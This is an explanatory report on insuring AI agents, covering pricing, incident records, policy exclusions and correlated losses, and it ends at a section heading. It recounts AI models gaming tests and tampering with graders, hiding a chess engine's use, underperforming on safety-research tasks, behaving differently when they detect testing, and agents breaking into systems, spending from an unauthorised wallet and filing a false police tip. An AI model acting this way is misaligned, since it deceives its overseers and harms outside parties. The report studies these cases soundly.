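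Some benchmarks let agents score well without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in tests of agents and presents BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search for such exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 leading models on tasks with several steps and tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the grading code. Skipped checks matter particularly to insurers because the result may look fine until a customer relies on it. Before accepting a low failure rate, an underwriter should ask whether the tester looked for shortcuts like these.

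Losses can also grow while the failure rate stays the same. UK AISI warns that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This would raise severity in the premium formula without changing probability.

Small changes in an agent's instructions can have large effects on its behavior. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that he was testing its ability at chess and left a chess program within its reach. Astra used the program in all 20 games without admitting it. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", Astra used it in none of five games. That result is consistent with a true rate as high as 45%, which would still be a big drop. Hoang argues that the original instruction was ambiguous.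 It hardly matters to an insurer whether Astra cheated or misunderstood, since either could cause a claim. The test needs to give the agent the same instructions it will have at work.

Another problem is that some models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The low rate may be genuine, but an underwriter has less reason to trust it than if the model could not tell a test from real work.

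A model can behave worse under test than in ordinary use. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It did seriously harmful things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. For a model like this, a test could overstate the failures that customers would see.

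OpenAI found a related effect when it gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of similar coding tasks and described one of each pair as safety research. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks described as safety research and 16% on the others. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. An insurer therefore can't correct test results with a single discount or surcharge, because the error may be in either direction.

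The best check would be to compare the test results with real conversations after the policy starts. If the agent failed in 0.02% of test conversations, reviewers who read a random 50,000 real ones should find about ten failures. If they find 40, the test was too lenient and the insurer should raise the price at renewal. Doing this for many policies would show which tests predict failures.

Cyber insurance offers weaker evidence that technical checks benefit insurers. Trout and colleagues compare the quarter of large US cyber insurers that paid the smallest share of premiums in claims with the quarter that paid the largest. The gap between them grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 during the ransomware attacks of 2020 and 2021. The paper attributes this partly to some insurers selecting customers better and helping them with security. That may be true, but sorting insurers by their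 results would produce a gap even if they differed only in luck.

### Usage data from model providers

To calculate the exposure term, insurers need an accurate measure of how much customers use an agent. Foundation model providers already have much of this information, and Trout and colleagues suggest that they share it with insurers, much as a device in a car reports mileage to a motor insurer. Providers could also report which version of the model an agent uses, whether its content filters are on, and how often it takes high-impact actions such as making payments.

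These reports would show changes that an annual questionnaire misses. If the retailer's agent handled 3 million conversations instead of 1 million, the expected loss would triple to $150,000. If the retailer let the agent start giving financial advice, the average claim might rise too. A provider could report these changes in anonymised totals, without showing the insurer what any customer wrote.

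The insurer must count use in the same units as failures. For example, an agent may send the model 20 requests in one conversation. An insurer that applied a failure rate of 0.02% per conversation to 20 million requests would then expect 4,000 failures instead of 200 and charge 20 times too much.

Provider data is harder for a policyholder to manipulate than its own report, but it may be incomplete because a provider can't see requests sent to a competitor's model or to one that the policyholder runs on its own computers. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely on frequent audits and tests first and to add provider data later, mainly to make cover affordable for smaller companies.

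### Performance guarantees that already rely on tests

For several years, insurers have used tests to set the price of insuring simpler AI systems. The reinsurer Munich Re issued its first such policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Munich Re bases the premium for its product, aiSure, on the model's quality and the stability of its performance.

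In one version, the company selling an AI model guarantees its performance, and Munich Re covers the seller's payments if the model falls short. For example, TWAICE sells software that estimates the health of electric-car batteries without a physical test, and Munich Re backs TWAICE's promise that the estimates are accurate, as Carrier Management (2022) reported. The podcast Data Science Conversations also describes a 99.9% performance guarantee for detecting credit-card fraud and a 100% accuracy guarantee for finding faults in solar panels.

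Another version covers companies that use their own models. In an example from Munich Re, a bank replaces its property valuers with an AI model, and the policy pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That trigger seems harder to apply than an accuracy target, because people may disagree about what a valuer would have done.

These models suit test-based pricing because their errors are common, cheap and easy to identify. Suppose a fraud model makes 400 errors on 50,000 past transactions, a rate of 0.8%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 0.72% and 0.88%. If the seller guarantees a rate below 1%, the insurer can be confident that the model meets the guarantee on transactions like those in the test. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-cost events. An agent that fails in 0.02% of conversations and occasionally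 causes a huge claim poses almost the opposite kind of risk.

The main danger for the fraud model's insurer is that future transactions will differ from the tested ones. A Casualty Actuarial Society presentation (2023) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a bank starts serving customers in a new country. In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same input. Data Science Conversations describes a house-valuation system that lost more than $300 million because it failed to adjust when prices fell. Buyers would no longer pay as much for the same houses, and testing on the old prices would not have revealed this.

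In 2026 the insurer Mosaic began offering up to €15 million of cover with aiSure. The cover pays automatically when a model misses an agreed target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, told the newspaper that the target depends on the model and on what its seller has promised the customer. A measurable target avoids arguments about what caused a loss, but both sides need to agree on who counts the errors. The cover is meant to complement existing policies for data breaches, outages and negligent deployment, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

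Armilla, a Canadian company, began by assessing AI models and selling warranties on their performance. In 2025 it introduced liability cover, with insurers at Lloyd's, for AI errors, including those of chatbots. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the cover can pay out if performance later falls below the assessed level. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% is easy to measure, but a single disastrous answer among a million good ones would barely change the average. A buyer worried about such an answer would need to check whether the policy covers it.

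## Incident and claims records as loss data

An insurer can learn from past claims how much failures cost, which it cannot learn by testing an agent. Claims involving agents are still scarce, so an insurer might use public incident databases, lawsuits and the reports that AI developers publish about their own models.

### What a loss record has to contain

Suppose a retailer's refund agent pays some customers twice. To use the event in its prices, an insurer needs six facts:

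- *Event:* the agent sent 400 customers a second refund.
- *Cause:* a database update hid the first refund from the agent.
- *System and version:* the agent's release, its underlying model and the tools it could use.
- *Exposure:* the agent handled 90,000 conversations that month.
- *Cost:* the retailer lost $27,000 and spent $4,500 correcting its accounts.
- *Date:* when the failure began, when the retailer noticed and when the insurer paid.

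The loss comes to 35 cents a conversation, but the insurer can't base a price on that figure alone. If ten similar agents each handled 90,000 conversations that month and only this one failed, the average loss is 3.5 cents a conversation. The insurer therefore also needs usage figures for the agents that caused no loss.

Trout and colleagues propose a shared database with most of these fields, plus forensic data such as logs of the tools an agent used. Their list doesn't include exposure, which would have to come from policy records or model providers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and system documentation for investigators. Logs matter because agents often fail by giving plausible wrong answers while appearing to work normally.

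### What the public databases record

The AI Incident Database relies on news coverage and submissions from the public. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index. The OECD's largely automated monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. At that pace it would add nearly 4,000 a year, 11 times the AI Incident Database's total. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that past totals can change because the AI Incident Database keeps updating earlier years.

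Few entries in the AI Incident Database resemble an insurance claim involving a business agent. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses an AI model to classify the entries. Time reports that since 2023 deepfake videos have figured in more incidents than self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. By the repository's classification, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. That category is the closest to an agent's mistakes, but a rise in deepfake incidents would lower its share even if agents were no more reliable.

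Lawsuits are closer to insurance claims. Trout and colleagues found 173 suits over generative AI filed from 2023 to 2025 in a George Washington University database of AI litigation, after removing four duplicates. Some are copyright disputes over training data, which are of little use for judging the risk of a refund agent. Suits also record a plaintiff's allegations, and many end in private settlements months or years after the event.

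| Fact | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Summary of news reports | AI-written summary of news reports | The plaintiff's account |
| Cause | Broad category | Short AI-written explanation | Often disputed |
| System and version | Usually the product, rarely the version | Usually the product, rarely the version | The product or company sued |
| Exposure | No | No | No |
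| Cost | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes a demand, less often the settlement |
| Date | Yes | Usually the date of the news | Filing date, perhaps long after the harm |

The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) names two companies whose systems the agents breached, Hugging Face and Modal. Its summary doesn't give the cost of either breach or how many times the agents had run without a breach.

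Specialists who track only agent incidents depend heavily on developers to report them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR found many of the accounts hard to grade because they contained too little information.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI began regular reporting on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, including those that affect outsiders. An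 insurer would most want prompt notice of cases that affect outsiders, because those outsiders may have a claim.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) says that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one June case, which OpenAI discovered in September, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to finish a task. News reports disagree on when the oldest case occurred. Forlini dates it to January 2026, while NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* says the first six reports included one from October 2025.

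The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
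| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after searching old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI emailed the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the case was missing from OpenAI's first six reports. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. That would rule out the largest claims, but Australia still had to pay for a forensic investigation and a government taskforce. An insurer would need those figures to work out how much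 a breach costs when no records are stolen.

OpenAI's published cases are also a selection. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters broke the story. OpenAI explained that the episode did not amount to a security incident. NDTV reports that OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after others had made it public. OpenAI warns that its reports are not comprehensive and do not show how often misalignment occurs, so an insurer that divided the 19 cases by OpenAI's total usage would get a meaningless rate.

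### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, published its number of test runs, which could be used to calculate an incident rate. Its July review found three break-ins among its cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000 runs. According to SecurityWeek, a fourth incident soon turned up in a batch of transcripts that the review had missed.

A later, much wider search by Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the July rate. One of the incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same company, so the count depends on how an incident is defined. Neither rate applies to a refund agent, because Anthropic had told these models to attack what they believed were simulated targets and had switched off the safeguards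 that customers' models have.

The July incidents also show that claims records would miss intrusions that victims don't notice. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Neither would have made a claim if Anthropic had not done so.

On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and two cases in which a model reached public data without paying the usual fee. On 18 July another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic discovered this 72 days later. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic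 reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, left most of the organisations unnamed at their request.

An underwriter can use these cases to write better questions. Because of the false tip, she can ask whether an applicant's agent can submit forms on live websites, and because of the unpaid data, she can ask what happens when the agent finds someone else's access credentials. The cases also suggest kinds of loss that an insurer might not have priced, such as a bill from a data provider, but they don't show how often such incidents happen.

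The delays would distort a frequency estimate anyway. Insurers normally correct for late claims using past patterns. If an insurer has usually learned of roughly 40% of a year's incidents by year-end, then 20 known incidents imply about 50 in total. This correction requires a stable pattern, but OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their cases in bursts, when they went back through old records. A count made on 1 July 2026 would have missed most of the cases from May and June.

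### AIUC's index of incidents per unit of usage

Road-safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. In an appendix to the paper by Trout and colleagues, AIUC attempted something similar for AI by building one index of incidents and another of usage, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's reports of harmful content and complaints, and Anthropic's account bans and reports of harmful content. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice to offset the many consumer measures.

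| | 2023 | 2025 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.77 | +94% |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.26 | +339% |
| Incidents per unit of usage | 1 | 0.196 | −56% |

Trout and colleagues round the growth rates to 100% and 350%. Over two years, incidents grew by a factor of 3.77 and usage by a factor of 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

The paper tested the result by leaving out one series at a time. The ratio for 2025 then ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level, so the fall did not depend on any single series. With two series left out at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 cases, and the paper attributes the exception to missing data.

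However, some of these figures don't fit the stated method. Removing one series from a simple average of four can raise it by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03, but the paper reports 5.94 without the AI Incident Database. The calculation must handle missing years in a way the paper doesn't explain.

Trout and colleagues admit several larger weaknesses. The index has only three annual data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. The incident data mix harm with blocked attempts and unproven allegations, and account bans can rise simply because a company gets better at detecting misuse. The usage data mostly cover consumers, and models that reason at length process more text without necessarily doing more work.

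The authors also suspect that the public record misses a growing share of incidents because AI failures are becoming too ordinary to report. This could account for the whole result. If true incidents had grown at the same rate as usage while the recorded share dropped from 50% to 10%, the ratio would still have fallen by 80%.

Comparing incidents and usage at the same company avoids some of these problems and shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's content reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so reports per message fell by about 12%.

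Even a real fall of 80% would not justify an 80% cut in premiums. A customer whose usage grew as fast as the index would have 3.77 times as many incidents, and the index doesn't measure how much each one costs.

### Laws that require incident reports

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. The reports go to governments:

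| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What insurers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No right to see reports |
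| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | National authorities for systems, the EU's AI Office for models | Usually 15 days for high-risk systems | Very little |

California's law covers events such as a death caused by a loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, and a wrong refund would not. The EU's duty for high-risk systems covers more ordinary business uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. But Trout and colleagues note that much of the EU data will be available only to regulators.

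Laws that require companies to notify victims may help insurers more, because a victim who knows about a loss can claim for it. California's 2002 data breach law was the first of many such state laws and helped give cyber insurers breaches to count. On 9 October the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify parties affected by security incidents, according to The Business Times.

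### The Closed Claims Project

Anaesthesia is the main precedent for learning from pooled claims. Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose steeply in the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project. Malpractice insurers let practising anaesthetists review their files on finished claims. The anaesthetists filled in a standard form for each claim, covering the patient, the procedure, what went wrong, the severity of the injury, the quality of care and the payment. Because the claims were finished, the cost was known and the review could not affect a pending lawsuit.

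The reviewers found that breathing problems caused many of the worst injuries, and judged that better monitoring would have prevented many of them. These findings supported wider use of devices that measure blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the recommended practices, according to Trout and colleagues.

They also cite a tenfold fall in deaths, from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and say that many regard the project and other insurers' efforts as a major cause. The project deserves some credit, but probably for much less than the whole fall, which is measured from a decade before the project began. Harvard's teaching hospitals wrote their own monitoring standards in the mid-1980s, and drugs, equipment and training also improved. The size of the fall is disputed too. Robert Lagasse,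 an anaesthetist who reviewed the evidence in 2002, found about one anaesthesia-related death in 13,000 procedures at two hospital networks in the 1990s.

The trend in claims is ambiguous. Death and permanent brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% by the 1990s. That could mean there were fewer severe injuries, but adding 75 minor claims to a group of 100 that included 56 severe ones would also reduce the severe share to 32%.

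The project couldn't answer the question because it had no count of the patients who received anaesthetics without making a claim, but it could still identify causes. A pool of agent claims could also be used to identify causes, long before there was enough usage data to support a price.

### Why competing insurers hesitate to share

An insurer with more claims data than its rivals can price more accurately, and it gains the least from a pool. Suppose one insurer has 40 comparable claims and another has 10. The typical random error in a claim frequency is about one divided by the square root of the number of claims:

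| | Claims | Error alone | Error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger insurer | 40 | 16% | 14% |
| Smaller insurer | 10 | 32% | 14% |

The larger insurer would give up its whole advantage to reduce its error by two percentage points. Trout and colleagues expect the data behind this advantage to go out of date within months. They are probably right, but pooled data would go out of date just as quickly, which weakens the case for paying to build a pool.

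Competition law is a smaller obstacle than it might seem, because the US McCarran-Ferguson Act allows insurers to pool claims data, although agreeing on policy wording or minimum requirements is legally riskier. Policyholders may be harder to persuade, since a detailed account of a failure could help someone sue them. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information for this reason.

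Anonymous reporting reduces that fear. NASA has long run a confidential reporting system for aviation safety, and in April 2025 the nonprofit MITRE launched a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems. In cyber insurance, large insurers kept incident data to themselves for years before forming a joint data company, CyberAcuView, in 2021. It gives members an analysis of their combined data without showing them one another's claim files.

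A similar pool for agents could start with the facts that stay useful longest. A two-year-old claim is little help in estimating how often today's agents fail, but it still shows what it costs to settle a dispute over bad financial advice. If insurers also recorded the model version behind each claim, the pool could show when a single update had caused losses for several insurers.

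## AI exclusions and losses that strike many policyholders at once

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered silently, meaning by policies that never mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to remove some of this coverage. A few specialists instead sell affirmative coverage, which explicitly names and prices AI risk. Neither approach yet gives insurers a good way to price the risk of a single fault hitting thousands of their customers in the same week.

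### Which existing policies might pay

Business policies mostly cover kinds of harm, whether a person or a machine caused them, so AI losses can fall under several:

| Policy | What it normally covers | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, and some harm from publishing, such as libel | A chatbot defames a competitor |
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' losses from mistakes in a service | An agent gives a client bad tax advice |
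| Cyber | Security failures and data breaches | An attacker tricks an agent into revealing customer records |
| Employment practices | Claims by staff and job applicants | A hiring tool discriminates |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims against a company's managers | Shareholders sue because the company overstated what its AI could do |

The last two examples come from the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), which argues that many traditional policies should cover AI losses.

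Cyber and general liability policies may both fail to cover a loss caused by an AI agent. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder, whereas this agent used valid credentials. General liability insurance would probably not cover the loss either, because the standard US form does not count electronic data as physical property.

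Silent coverage does sometimes pay for AI losses. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five insurance respondents said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those clients were fully covered. But an insurer that pays such a claim may record it as an ordinary professional error and so learn nothing about its AI risk.

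### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that much of the US market uses. It proposed 1 January 2026 as the effective date for its AI forms, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). There are three, all optional additions to general liability cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

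| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", as quoted in Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. That would include almost any agent built on a language model. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. Suppose a foreman uses a chatbot to draft a scaffolding checklist, misses an error in it, and a plank later falls on a passer-by. Builders have long insured against such accidents,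 but the insurer could now argue that the accident arose out of generative AI.

The same forms hardly change a retailer's coverage for its refund agent. If the agent pays customers twice, the retailer loses money, but nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so general liability insurance would not have covered the loss even without them. Verisk is considering further exclusions aimed specifically at agents, according to Hindustan Times.

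The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover financial mistakes, namely E&O, D&O and fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage benefit plans. Its proposed wording bars claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. It also bars claims over a company's failure to spot AI content made by someone else and over its internal AI policies. Read literally, the wording could leave an accountant without cover for an ordinary error because she had used AI to summarise a client's files. The word "alleged" means a plaintiff might trigger the exclusion just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

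### How widely insurers use them

State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants.

However, approval allows insurers to use an exclusion without requiring them to, so counting approved forms overstates how far insurers have withdrawn from covering AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were using them. No leading court case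 has yet settled what the forms mean.

Customers can also resist exclusions through their brokers. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that it would advise clients to leave any insurer that imposed AI exclusions. That threat should protect large companies better than small ones, which have less business to move. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, published in December, still predicts that exclusions will spread to D&O and E&O policies.

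### The affirmative policies on sale

Most of the dedicated AI insurance products are less than two years old. Armilla AI raised its coverage limit in January (Armilla AI, 2026), and Chaucer and Armilla announced a combined product in February (Chaucer and Armilla AI, *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*, 2026). Mayflower and Hadron launched a US programme in June. Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 2027 (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

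| Product | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Up to $50 million | Errors by AI models |
| Armilla AI, with Lloyd's backing | Up to $25 million | Wrong answers, agents' mistakes, data leaks, property damage and regulatory investigations |
| Chaucer and Armilla AI | $25 million or more for AI, plus $10 million for cyber | Separate AI and cyber policies, with rules for dividing a mixed loss |
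| Mayflower and Hadron | Not in the announcement | D&O, employment and E&O claims over AI, including those that older policies exclude |
| Cowbell | Not yet known | Agents that exceed their authority, misdirected payments, runaway usage charges and data exposure |

Cyber insurers have also begun to confirm in writing that they cover AI-related security failures, though the amount covered can be small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that could claim only $500,000 for an AI loss.

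The largest AI developers want far more cover than any of these products offers. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the startup Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that cover in the billions does not exist. Ross (2026) reports that Testudo has backing from Lloyd's.

Sellers of AI cover have published little about how many policies they have sold. Over 90% of business leaders in a Geneva Association survey said they needed generative AI cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it, according to Trout and colleagues, but a survey answer doesn't commit a company to buy. EconoFact notes that many AI policies cover risks that older policies may already include, so a company whose older policies don't exclude AI could pay twice for the same protection. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report their AI policies and premiums separately, as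 US regulators already do for cyber, which would show whether companies are buying.

### How one fault reaches many policyholders

The three model providers with over 80% of the enterprise market are the most obvious source of shared faults. The 80% figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in one of them, Anthropic. It describes the whole market, and one insurer's customers might rely on these providers more or less than the market does.

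A shared fault can arise without an attack. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing delusions. The fault would have affected every application using the updated version.

Trout and colleagues list other causes of losses that could strike many policyholders at once. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on. Security researchers found a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. A single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for behaviour that was previously legally safe.

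Many developers keep a backup model from a second provider, which limits the damage from an outage. The backup helps much less when the main model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because someone has to notice the errors before switching.

Specialists disagree about how new the risk of simultaneous AI losses is. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that staff at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter think AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers. Yet Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) acknowledges that AI may create new ones. An outage at a model provider resembles the cloud outages that cyber insurers have modelled for years, but a week of plausible wrong answers from a model does not.

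An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 related claims from one provider's error.

### A worked book of 1,000 policies

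Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a $1 million limit, and each has a 1% chance a year of a full loss. The average loss is $10 million a year, regardless of how the losses are related. The insurer also needs to know the one-in-200-year loss, the amount that its losses have about a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss of that size.

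| How the policies are related | Average loss | One-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 are independent | $10 million | About $19 million |
| 800 depend on three providers (400, 250 and 150 policies), each with its own 1% chance of a fault | $10 million | About $400 million |
| 800 share one fault with a 1% chance | $10 million | About $800 million |

In the last two rows, the other 200 policies remain independent. The middle row may be more realistic, since a bad update usually affects one provider. Even so, the insurer would need enough capital to cover a loss about 20 times as large as in the independent case.

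If investors want 10% a year on the capital the insurer holds above its average loss, that return adds about $900 to the price of each policy when losses are independent and about $79,000 when the policies share one fault. With the $10,000 average loss included, the shared-fault premium is roughly $89,000 for $1 million of cover, which few companies would pay. A large insurer could charge less, because its other businesses would probably not have a disastrous year at the same time.

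Any ten years of past claims has a 90% chance of including no losses from the shared fault. Without those losses, the insurer pays only about $2 million a year. An insurer that set prices from such a record would charge a fifth of the true average loss and believe its prices were adequate.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating between agents

Agents can also fail together by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

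Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Detecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Early warnings worked better. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% when the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% of agents still cheated despite the same warning when the record showed an acceptance.

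Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

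These results are good evidence that failures inside one company may not be independent. An insurer that tests a policyholder's agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they fail as a team. The evidence is weaker for separate policyholders, whose agents do not normally read the same record, though they may use the same public code. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

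The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. An insurer might want to steer customers toward that model, but they would then all depend on one provider. The ranking also may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

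When many agents in one company make the same mistake, the policy also has to specify whether that is one loss or many. Suppose an agent's error costs 500 customers $2,000 each, and the policyholder pays the first $10,000 of every claim. The insurer owes nothing if these are 500 separate claims, but $990,000 if they are a single claim. After 9/11, insurers and property owners had a similar dispute, worth billions of dollars, over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest stating in advance whether similar errors, such as those caused by one bad dataset, count as one loss.

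### What catastrophe models still lack

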